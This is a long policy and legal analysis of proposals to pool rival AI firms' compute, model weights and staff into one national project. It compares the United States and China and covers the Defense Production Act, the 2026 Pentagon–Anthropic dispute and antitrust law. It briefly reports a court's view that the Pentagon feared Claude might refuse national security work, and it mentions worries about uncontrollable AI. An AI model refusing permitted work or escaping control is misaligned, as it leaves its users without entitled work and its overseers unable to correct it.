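# Pooling rival firms' compute, model weights and teams into one national AI effort: the United States and China compared

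## What would be combined, and who has proposed it

The most capable AI models come from a small number of companies in the United States and China, which compete for customers, researchers and chips. Since 2024, several American writers and one commission of the US Congress have argued that the government should take a leading role in AI development for national security reasons. Some of them expect this to bring the rival companies together. As of December 2026, no such merger has taken place in either country. Judging whether a government could combine the companies into one project, and how fast, therefore requires a clear idea of what there is to combine and evidence from related cases, such as rivals who shared patents in wartime or two laboratories that merged under one owner.

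### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. Making one starts with accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend. A company networks many thousands of them into a cluster that can work on one task. "Compute" means both the processing capacity of these chips and the amount of calculation done with them.

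The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are more or less random at the start. In a training run, the cluster feeds text and other data through the model, measures how far its predictions miss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps continuously, a huge number of times, over weeks or months. Each accelerator handles only a slice of the work, so the accelerators must keep exchanging results, and one slow connection can hold them all up. Ten thousand chips scattered among ten owners are therefore not equivalent to ten thousand chips in one building.

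Training produces a file of model weights. Anyone who has the weights and the accompanying code can run the model, and the file is quick to copy, which is why theft takes up so much of the argument over national projects. Making the next model also takes a software stack, the layers of programs from chip instructions up to training code that make a cluster usable (Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN are the main examples in the two countries). It also takes a team that knows which data helped, why the last run went wrong, and what to do when a thousand chips go offline at night, and much of that knowledge is not written down.

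Some of these assets combine better than others. Companies can pool their compute if the machines can work together. Their model weights are harder to combine because two companies' models usually differ in size and internal layout, so averaging the weights generally won't produce a better model. A merged project would have to continue from one company's model, start afresh, or train a new model on the outputs of the old ones, a technique called distillation. Teams can be combined only to the extent that people agree to join and can settle on a common way of working.

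### Three degrees of pooling

Pooling means putting the resources of several competing firms to one shared use. Talk of a "Manhattan Project for AI" tends to leave unclear how far the pooling would go.

| | Compute | Model weights | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared access** | Each firm keeps its clusters and gives others time on them | Each firm keeps its weights; others use the model through an interface, or hold a copy for a limited purpose | Staff stay with their employers |
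| **Joint training run** | Several firms' clusters, or one new cluster, work on a single run | The run produces one new set of weights under shared control; older models stay with their makers | Firms lend staff to the run and go on existing |
| **Full merger** | One command decides what every cluster does | One body holds all the weights and chooses which models to continue | One staff under one leadership |

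Shared access requires the least from the firms, because they can set it up and end it by contract, and none has to show a rival how it built anything. A joint training run is a much bigger step, since engineers from one company would have to see the other's training code and data methods, and someone would have to decide whose software stack to use. In a full merger, the owners would also have to agree on what each company was worth, what would happen to its commercial products, and who would be in charge.

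A government might come close to the last result without buying any firm. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, studied the extreme case of a single project under direct government control, without taking a position on whether it would be wise. She noted that if the state directed enough computing resources to its own project, nobody outside it could carry out a frontier training run, though it is disputed whether the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on industrial output for national defence, permits this. The firms would still legally exist and could keep selling the models they already had. Their researchers would have a strong reason to join the government project, because it would have the chips, but whether they would do so is a guess.

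### The prediction of a merged laboratory

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the idea its best-known form in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). In his account, AI capabilities keep jumping until scientists, executives and officials agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all mental work) is close. An alarming demonstration, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories, then prompts Washington to act. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. He expected this to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, a period that is only now beginning.

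He did not think the researchers would necessarily become government employees. He thought the most likely form was a joint venture between the big cloud companies, the AI laboratories and the government, perhaps through defence contracts, much like Boeing's relationship with the Pentagon. Once the dangerous period had passed, the companies would go back to pursuing civilian uses privately. He cited the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 as a precedent for companies taking part voluntarily. The precedent is weak, because under those commitments every company kept its weights, staff and customers.

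Aschenbrenner gave four reasons for a national effort. He argued that a startup cannot defend itself against a determined foreign intelligence service, and that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be something like a nuclear arsenal, which no chief executive should control alone. He also thought competing companies would race through the most dangerous stage because none could risk pausing, whereas a coordinated effort could use part of its lead to take precautions. Finally, he wanted to bring the best scientists together and "use every GPU we can find" to compete with China.

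Not all of this requires a merger. The government could guard several laboratories, as it guards the plants of several defence contractors, and put each under a lawful chain of command. The race between American companies is a better reason to pool, although a binding agreement to slow down might also address that. Only the goal of using everyone's chips and scientists for one task requires at least a joint training run.

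Aschenbrenner used two historical examples to discuss timing. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for about $6,000 in research money, and the full-scale bomb effort began in December 1941. In March 2020, by contrast, the American response to Covid went from denial to trillions in spending within weeks. Both examples show how long a government takes to decide, but neither involved combining rival firms that already had the product on sale. On combining firms, Aschenbrenner said only that a couple of years' notice would be valuable for security work, for briefing officials and for building "a functioning merged lab". He wrote of the legal and organisational form that "how all these details shake out is a story for another day."

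### The commission's Manhattan Project

Five months later the idea gained some official backing. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, put it first in its 2024 *Recommendations*. The commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before anyone else.

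They named two instruments. One was authority for the executive branch to sign funded multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The other was a "DX rating" for items in the AI supply chain. DX is the top rating in the Pentagon's priorities system, which requires suppliers to fill rated orders before ordinary ones, so suppliers would have to fill the project's orders first.

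Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, justified the recommendation to Reuters by saying that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power, and that China "is racing towards AGI". According to the report, which ThePrint carried, the commission gave no specific investment strategy. The commission also did not propose merging any companies. As written, its recommendation amounts to large purchases and priority access to supplies, which would unify the companies much less than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. Several leading companies could hold contracts and still compete as hard as before.

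### Gladstone AI's design

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the most practical detail. Harris and Harris work at Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and data centre builders.

Their first reason for a national project was again espionage. They judged that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories. Since American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, they argued, Beijing may learn of an advance before Washington does. Some of the evidence is public, such as the case of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, but a lot of it is testimony from unnamed insiders, which outsiders cannot check. Their other reasons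 were that commercial pressure leads companies to cut corners on controlling their systems, and that superintelligence would give a few people extraordinary power unless someone set up oversight beforehand.

Even so, most of the specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including people in government, did not want the government to run such a project day to day. The pair suggested that the Department of Energy supervise it, but only by setting high-level direction and monitoring security, control and the chain of command. The laboratories would do the technical work in a public-private partnership.

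They also had a financial reason to favor the same approach. They put the big cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending for 2025 at $300 billion, mostly for AI, which was close to a fifth of all federal discretionary spending. The government could hardly replace that money, so the project would need to keep private investors by paying out profits from any models it could safely sell. They did raise a merger here, in two footnotes. They wanted the investment concentrated in a single project, and they imagined dividing the revenue according to each laboratory's market value at the time of "a potential merger between labs". They conceded that this carried a risk of regulatory capture, where the regulated firms end up steering the regulator, and that only the largest laboratories might still be able to take part.

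Data centre security may affect the project's speed more than the financial plan does. Several teams had studied whether an existing data centre could be brought up to the security level that Harris and Harris thought necessary, and had preliminarily concluded that it could not. Intelligence specialists also told Harris and Harris that the links between separate campuses would be too vulnerable. If both points hold, a properly secured project could not simply take over the companies' existing clusters. It would have to build new facilities, which Harris and Harris expected to take years, however quickly the legal work was finished. A government in a hurry might start on the existing machines and accept the risk, which is roughly what they wanted to avoid.

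### Public ownership without a merger

Much of the American debate in 2026 has been about who should own the AI companies, which is a separate question from whether to combine them. In June, President Trump said the federal government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times's *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). One plan would have OpenAI donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic stayed out. Shares in all three companies would give the government a claim on their profits and perhaps some votes, but the companies would still train their models separately.

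In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a conditional case for full nationalisation. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argued that the two companies may never earn enough to satisfy investors, but that the public would lose something valuable if they collapsed. In that case, they wrote, the state should take over both companies and split each in two. Research would go to bodies like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress. The data centres would become something like water or power utilities, with local or regional owners. Schneier and Sanders mainly wanted to serve the public interest through open models that are accountable to voters and carry no advertising. They also expected savings, because scientific cooperation could replace the "perpetually dueling training runs" of rival companies.

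That last reason supports pooling, since a joint training run would be one way to get the savings. The rest of the plan points away from it. Regional utilities are close to the opposite of one command over all compute, and the plan would turn the two companies into government agencies, not a single agency. It would also bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let the dissatisfied leave. That may be a fair bargain for a public service, but it would hurt a project trying to assemble the country's best team in a few months.

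The journalist Spencer Ackerman was blunter, calling for expropriation in a column of 30 October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Three days later, after readers had taken this for a rescue plan, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he would never bail the owners out. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects all such proposals. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he wrote that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. That pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't settle whether AI is the exception, which Aschenbrenner and Harris and Harris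 argue it is.

### What nobody has worked out

The fullest list of open questions comes from two opponents of a national project, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They considered a US National Project a likely course for the government and a very dangerous one. They expected it to rush development, alarm other nuclear powers and quite possibly end with AI that nobody can control, and they would prefer an international halt. But they thought centralisation would make it easier for a government that changed its mind to stop, because there would be fewer developers to coordinate.

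How such a project "could bring in other AI development projects" is one of the questions they marked as especially important. Centralising could speed the project up and lengthen its lead, they reasoned, and it might be needed to preserve the state's monopoly on force. They wanted the work done in advance because the real occasion could be rushed and chaotic. Under this heading they asked:

- which legal and institutional routes exist, with Title I of the Defense Production Act as their example;
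- what incentives were at play when governments nationalised industries in the past;
- what would make a company willing to join, from help with security, payment, extra compute and good data to patriotism and legal requirements;
- what past scientific and military collaborations between countries can teach, and what would bring other countries in;
- how likely the government is to centralise developers at all, and what that decision would turn on;
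- how the government could prohibit projects that refuse to comply.

In the same section, they also asked whether there should be one mega-project or several under a common roof, and how a partnership might later become full nationalisation. These are mostly questions about law and incentives. Their questions about bringing developers in don't cover whether two companies' clusters can run the same training code, whether researchers would join along with their company, or how many months any of it would take.

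### The firms in each country

In the United States, a merger would have to start with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest public models. Trump's list had xAI in place of Google. xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, and SpaceX went public this summer. Meta is another candidate, as are cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on the cloud companies' compute, so acquiring either laboratory's weights and staff would not include the clusters it uses. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, so Situational Awareness lists it among the allies to bring in.

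The corporate structures also complicate the idea of dividing revenue by market value. A share price would give a market value for OpenAI or Anthropic, both of which filed for stock market listings in June. But Google's market value would include its search engine, and SpaceX's would include its rocket business.

The Chinese field is at least as crowded. The Next Web reported in September 2026 (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*) that American security agencies had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of distilling American models on a large scale. A House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) repeated the charge in November, with annexes on state support for AI developers and on Zhipu, another developer, and its connection with the Chinese military's cyber force. Huawei designs the main domestic accelerators. The three big state-owned telecom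 companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, run large computing centres.

American authors often assume that Beijing could bring these firms together more easily. Harris and Harris wrote that the Chinese Communist Party is better able than the US government to concentrate hardware and industry behind a state-backed project. They also thought a Chinese announcement in early 2025 of 1 trillion yuan in investment could be seen as a first move towards a nationally coordinated strategy. They valued the investment at $275 billion by adjusting for Chinese prices; at the ordinary exchange rate it was about half that. But the investment does not by itself imply pooling, because a government can as easily divide the money among competing companies.

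## The Pentagon's 2026 threat to compel Anthropic

Most plans for a national project assume that the companies would agree to join. In February 2026 the Pentagon made a much smaller demand of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It wanted the company to drop two restrictions from a contract, and it threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) if Anthropic kept refusing. The Pentagon never issued the order, so no court has decided what the Act lets a government demand of an AI laboratory. The dispute is still the closest the United States has come to compelling a frontier developer, and in response lawyers worked through arguments that a forced merger would also face.

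### From a contract clause to a blacklist

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon accepted terms that ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. That language removes the supplier's own restrictions and lets the military use a model for anything the law permits.

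Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until Friday to accept. According to the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the government threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms if the company refused. Anthropic refused on Thursday.

On Friday Trump instead told every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Officials normally reserve that label for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on government systems. Hegseth gave the military six months to switch to other products and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

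The contractor ban could have done the most damage. Amazon and Google both work for the Pentagon and both provide Anthropic's cloud computing, as Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, pointed out, so a ban on all their dealings with the company would have taken away the compute it runs on. They argued that Hegseth had no such power, because the law he was using covers only what the Pentagon buys, directly or through subcontractors. When the government wanted comparable restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei, Congress passed a statute. They also thought the week made no sense as a whole. On Tuesday Claude was so important that the government might have to compel its supply, and by Friday it was so dangerous that no agency could use it. (American forces reportedly used it in strikes on Iran hours after Trump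 announced the ban.)

Blacklisting is an odd way to assemble a national project, because it excludes a company whose weights and researchers the project would need. It might still frighten other companies into agreeing. OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work the day after the designation. The company said it had kept three red lines similar to Anthropic's, although the published wording may amount to little more than "all lawful use". If the Pentagon needs only one good model, it can use another supplier when a company refuses, but a project that needs every company's chips and staff has no substitute for the one that refuses.

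### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon ended up relying on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier without warning it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 normally gives the company 30 days' notice and a chance to reply, and any challenge goes to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Endrias and Rozenshtein found that the only publicly reported target under either law before 2026 was Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

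Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court's opinion, reports the formal steps that followed the announcement. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, Anthropic received notice by email the next day, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In late March a federal judge in California granted it a preliminary injunction, finding that the designation was likely unlawful. On 27 August the same judge struck down the blacklisting (Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Four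 weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The prediction in Endrias and Rozenshtein's title proved right in court in San Francisco but has so far proved wrong in Washington. Lawyers who are confident about how far the DPA goes could also be wrong, because judges may defer to the Pentagon more than a statute's wording suggests.

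On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse thought it would probably agree to, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

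The ultimatum ran for three days. Anthropic got a temporary order from one court about a month after the designation and a full ruling after six months, but the question was still open after almost nine months. A company that fought an order to merge might wait as long for a final answer, but it could get a temporary order much sooner, and that could matter more.

### What the president can order under Title I

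Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, early in the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), three of its titles remain in force. Title I gives the government the power to compel companies. Title III authorizes loans, grants and purchase commitments to expand production. Title VII lets the government collect information from businesses, form agreements with industry and block certain transactions.

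Presidents often use the less coercive titles of the Defense Production Act. When Trump invoked the Act for energy supply in April 2026, his memos mentioned possible federal purchases and purchase commitments, according to Axios' *Trump invokes Cold War law in move to boost energy supply* (2026). President Biden had used Title VII in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs and the security of their model weights. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, objected that even this stretched a law about producing and acquiring tangible goods. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which Rozenshtein called an enormous escalation.

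Title I is the legal basis for priority ratings such as DX, which put government orders first. Under a rated order, Anthropic would have to process the Pentagon's requests to Claude before other customers' requests, but the Pentagon would get the same product as everyone else. The Pentagon routinely uses this power, including for software and IT services, and neither side of the dispute questioned it.

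The president can also require a company to accept a contract it doesn't want, if he finds the company capable of doing the work. This power is tied to the one over priorities, since he may force acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority". It doesn't cover employment contracts, an exception that had no bearing on the Anthropic dispute but would matter a good deal in a merger.

The broadest power is allocation, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever manner, and on whatever conditions, he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. During the Korean War, officials used it to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Trump and Biden used it to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Presidents have otherwise hardly used it since the 1950s, so there is little case law on what its broad wording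 means.

A company that defies an order risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein therefore expected that Anthropic, if it received one, would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant these within days.

### Whether the order is for a new product

Rozenshtein reduced the legal problem to two questions. The first is whether the Act lets the government demand a product the company doesn't make, or only redirect existing products on new terms. The second is whether the particular order requires an existing product or a new one.

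Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe they can force a company to accept contracts for things it doesn't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's court of appeals, found that the Act's text doesn't go that far and thought Congress would have needed to grant such a power clearly. The government's own regulation partly supports him, since 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c) lets a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, so an administration could remove this exemption, and the company would then have to argue that the Act itself forbids the order.

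Anthropic would probably invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear words from Congress before they accept that the executive has a vast and unfamiliar power. The Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, holding that a statutory power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. In a part of the opinion that only three justices joined, Chief Justice Roberts saw no exception to the doctrine for emergency or national security statutes, and counted the lack of any precedent against the president. The government has a decent reply, which is that Congress plainly meant the Defense Production Act (DPA) to let the president direct parts of the economy. That reply works well for orders that put the government ahead of other customers, but it weakens as the thing ordered differs more from products already on sale.

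Both sides could make a case about what Hegseth wanted, which was Claude without the two restrictions. The government would say that this is the same model with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic would say that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. The regulation also gives Anthropic some help, because the company may refuse a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless Commerce intervenes. Rozenshtein thought the allocation power's broad language slightly favoured the government on this question.

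He was more doubtful that the Pentagon could make Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in refusals, since a retrained model looks a lot like a new product. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York ruled against the government in one of those cases. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a gap-filling procedural law. The DPA is a much better basis for compulsion, but a court might still be unwilling to make a company build something it fundamentally objects to.

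A company ordered to retrain its model could also raise a free speech defence. If choosing how a model behaves is like an editor choosing what to print, an order to change that behaviour may compel the company to express values it rejects, which the First Amendment would forbid. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection goes. Nobody knows whether it covers training a language model.

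### Four orders that a merger would need

Rozenshtein's two questions also apply fairly well to mergers, though he was not writing about them. A government that wanted to combine the laboratories against their will would need at least their data-centre time and weights. It would also want the laboratories to train a new model, and it would have to put somebody in charge.

Data-centre time is the best supported of these. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rent out accelerators, so the government would be asking for priority access to an existing product. The Act defines "facilities" to include buildings and services relating to their use, which fits a data centre well, and it protects a supplier that breaks other contracts to comply. The government might not need to address OpenAI or Anthropic, since orders to their cloud suppliers could give a state project the machines, much as Hastings-Woodhouse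 imagined.

The objection is about scale. A priority order usually moves one delivery ahead of another, but a frontier training run might occupy much of a company's newest equipment for months. A court could see that as rationing a whole market, and the president already has to make special findings before controlling the general distribution of a material among civilians. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would tighten the limits by capping such control at one year, with one extension of up to 180 days, and a June proposal before the House Rules Committee (2026) would also tie it to declared emergencies. A laboratory that doesn't rent out its cluster could also argue that it doesn't perform the service in question, which would force the government to rely on the untested allocation power.

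It is less clear whether the Act covers an order to hand over weights. The weights already exist, so the company wouldn't have to build anything, and the Act's definition of "materials" includes technical information ancillary to the use of a product. Government lawyers could also point out that Claude already runs on classified networks. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models without selling the models themselves, so they would argue that the weights are not an item they supply. They would also argue that the weights are their most valuable property, so the government would at least have to compensate them. They would need to get to a judge very quickly, because a court can restore a cloud customer's place in the queue but can't undo what a rival's engineers learned from a week with the weights.

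An order to train a new model would face most of the same objections as forced retraining. The government's strongest textual support is the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item, and it could argue that training models is what these companies do. The companies would answer that they train models for themselves and don't sell training as a service to the state. I can't predict with any confidence how a court would rule, but the major questions doctrine seems a serious obstacle.

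The free speech defence would probably be weaker than in Anthropic's case if the government asked only for a capable model, and stronger if it dictated which values the model should express.

An order putting one laboratory's staff to work under a rival's direction would have the weakest legal basis. Title I covers goods, services and facilities, but its exception for employment contracts means the president can't use it to assign researchers to a new employer. The researchers could also resign. The government could present the order as a condition of an allocation of services and argue that defence subcontractors routinely follow a prime contractor's specifications, but a subcontractor delivers a part and keeps its own managers and secrets.

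A government relying on Title I alone might therefore get the machines and perhaps a copy of the weights, but still have to recruit staff. Section 708 of the Act, by contrast, provides for voluntary agreements among competitors. The Pentagon wants to use such agreements with its suppliers, according to Roque (2026) in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*.

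### The steel mills and the limit on seizure

Instead of issuing orders to the laboratories, the president could try to take them over, as Harry Truman tried to do with the steel industry. On 8 April 1952, with a strike about to stop production during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. A district judge ruled against him three weeks later, and on 2 June the Supreme Court agreed, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to act must come from a statute or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

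Truman could have tried to use the DPA's power to requisition property, but his lawyers told the Court that its procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to a history of the Act by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Lawyers today mostly use Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He thought a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. An AI company would argue that Congress deliberately let the requisition power expire, which would put a seizure in the weakest category. The government could reply that letting a power expire is not the same as forbidding its use, and that AI is a bigger emergency than a steel strike, but it would still need some legal authority for the seizure. Section 18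 of the Military Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order, but only for articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme, a description that fits a general-purpose model poorly.

Even after a lawful seizure, most of the work of merging the laboratories would remain. When Truman seized the steel mills, his commerce secretary asked the companies' presidents to keep running their own mills for the government, and the companies remained separate. If a president seized three laboratories in the same way, each would still have its own code and management.

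### Trump's assurance and the December deadline

In September 2026 technology leaders, including some at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, called for more regulation of AI. According to AP's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026), Trump answered on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. He maintained that existing law, including the Defense Production Act (DPA), gives the government the powers it needs to deal with an AI threat. Experts in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) warned that nobody had tested these tools on frontier models.

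Trump was talking about restraining AI companies, which is easier to reconcile with existing law than combining them. The government can stop buying from a company and perhaps direct chips away from it, but neither measure makes the company's staff build a model with a competitor's staff.

The DPA is also about to expire. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, but has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The latest full-year defence bill extended it to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) shows that a stopgap spending bill then moved the date to 11 December. The stopgap became law at the start of September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

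Congress had not passed another extension by 3 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that Senate leaders were still negotiating text that would combine a new stopgap with the annual defence bill. Both kinds of bill have carried DPA extensions before, so a renewal may well be included. Without one, the compulsion powers in Title I will lapse on 11 December, but the section on voluntary agreements will stay in force because it has no expiry date.

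### Why shares would not be enough

Trump suggested in June that the government take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If the companies agreed, this would avoid many of these legal fights, but a minority stake would not let the government merge them.

Under Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, a merger normally needs the approval of each company's board and then of holders of a majority of its voting shares. A government with 10 percent of three laboratories could vote for a merger at all three and be outvoted at each. The directors would also owe duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, so they could not approve a bad deal just because one large shareholder wanted it to serve national policy. Index fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard already hold large stakes in competing companies but cannot make them merge.

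The federal government's recent shareholdings give it limited control over companies. When it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The "golden share" it received in U.S. Steel in June 2025 is stronger because it lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad, but a veto can only block a company's actions. To order a merger as an owner, the government would need voting control of every laboratory involved. It would have to buy that control, persuade the owners to give it up, or get a law from Congress.

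## How American law lets competitors pool work: the 1917 aircraft patents and the 2020 pandemic agreement

Even if the laboratories wanted to combine without a government order, as Aschenbrenner expected, they would still have to deal with antitrust law, which Congress wrote largely to stop competitors from joining forces. The government has found ways around that law when it badly wanted rivals to cooperate. In 1917 it pushed aircraft manufacturers into sharing their patents, and in 2020 it gave medical suppliers legal cover to coordinate during the pandemic. Both arrangements left the companies separate, so they are good evidence about how long permission takes but only indirect evidence about a merger.

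### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements between competitors more or less automatically, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement does competition more harm than good. Courts would probably judge a joint training run under the rule of reason, because the companies would be making something together. If the companies also agreed to stop their separate training runs, a plaintiff could call that a limit on output.

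A good motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition itself was bad for safety. AI companies that called competition bad for national security would be making much the same argument, so they would have to take it to Congress rather than the courts.

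Section 7 of the Clayton Act (1914) forbids mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. Four laboratories with a quarter of the market each would score 4 × 25² = 2,500. If two of them merged, the score would rise by 1,250 to 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750. Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the score above 1,800. The real shares are uneven, and the companies could dispute how to define the market, perhaps by counting Chinese models, but a merger of two leading laboratories would start far above both thresholds.

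Cloud companies would have a separate problem. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) cites a passage in the same guidelines about mergers that create "a firm that can limit access" to things its rivals need. A project that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google would control most of the accelerators that outsiders could rent.

Before closing a large deal, companies must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission and wait 30 days. If the agencies want to investigate further, they issue a "second request" for documents, and the companies must wait another 30 days after complying. Investigations that reach this stage often last about a year. The Justice Department introduced a model timing agreement in July 2026 to raise the main issues earlier, according to Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews*. The agencies can end the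 waiting period early, so an administration that wanted the merger could finish its review in days.

During the wait, the companies must keep behaving as competitors. They may plan how to combine, but the buyer can't start running the seller's business, a violation lawyers call gun-jumping. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because two of them, XCL Resources and Verdun Oil, had started making decisions at the third, EP Energy, before the review was over, including stopping some of its new drilling. For AI laboratories, the equivalent would be moving one company's training run to make room for another's. A $5.6 million penalty would not deter them, but coordination before closing can also violate the Sherman Act, which carries much larger penalties.

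Even if a friendly administration declines to sue the companies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still can, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their damages. When T-Mobile bought Sprint, the Justice Department settled with the companies in July 2019, but a group of states that included California and New York took the case to trial. The states lost, but the companies didn't close the deal until about 23 months after announcing it.

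### What joint research gets

Congress made some room for cooperation in 1984, when American politicians were very worried about Japanese computing, by passing what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It extended the act from research to joint production in 1993. The act requires courts to judge a covered venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, anyone who successfully sues them over what they disclosed recovers actual damages rather than the usual triple damages.

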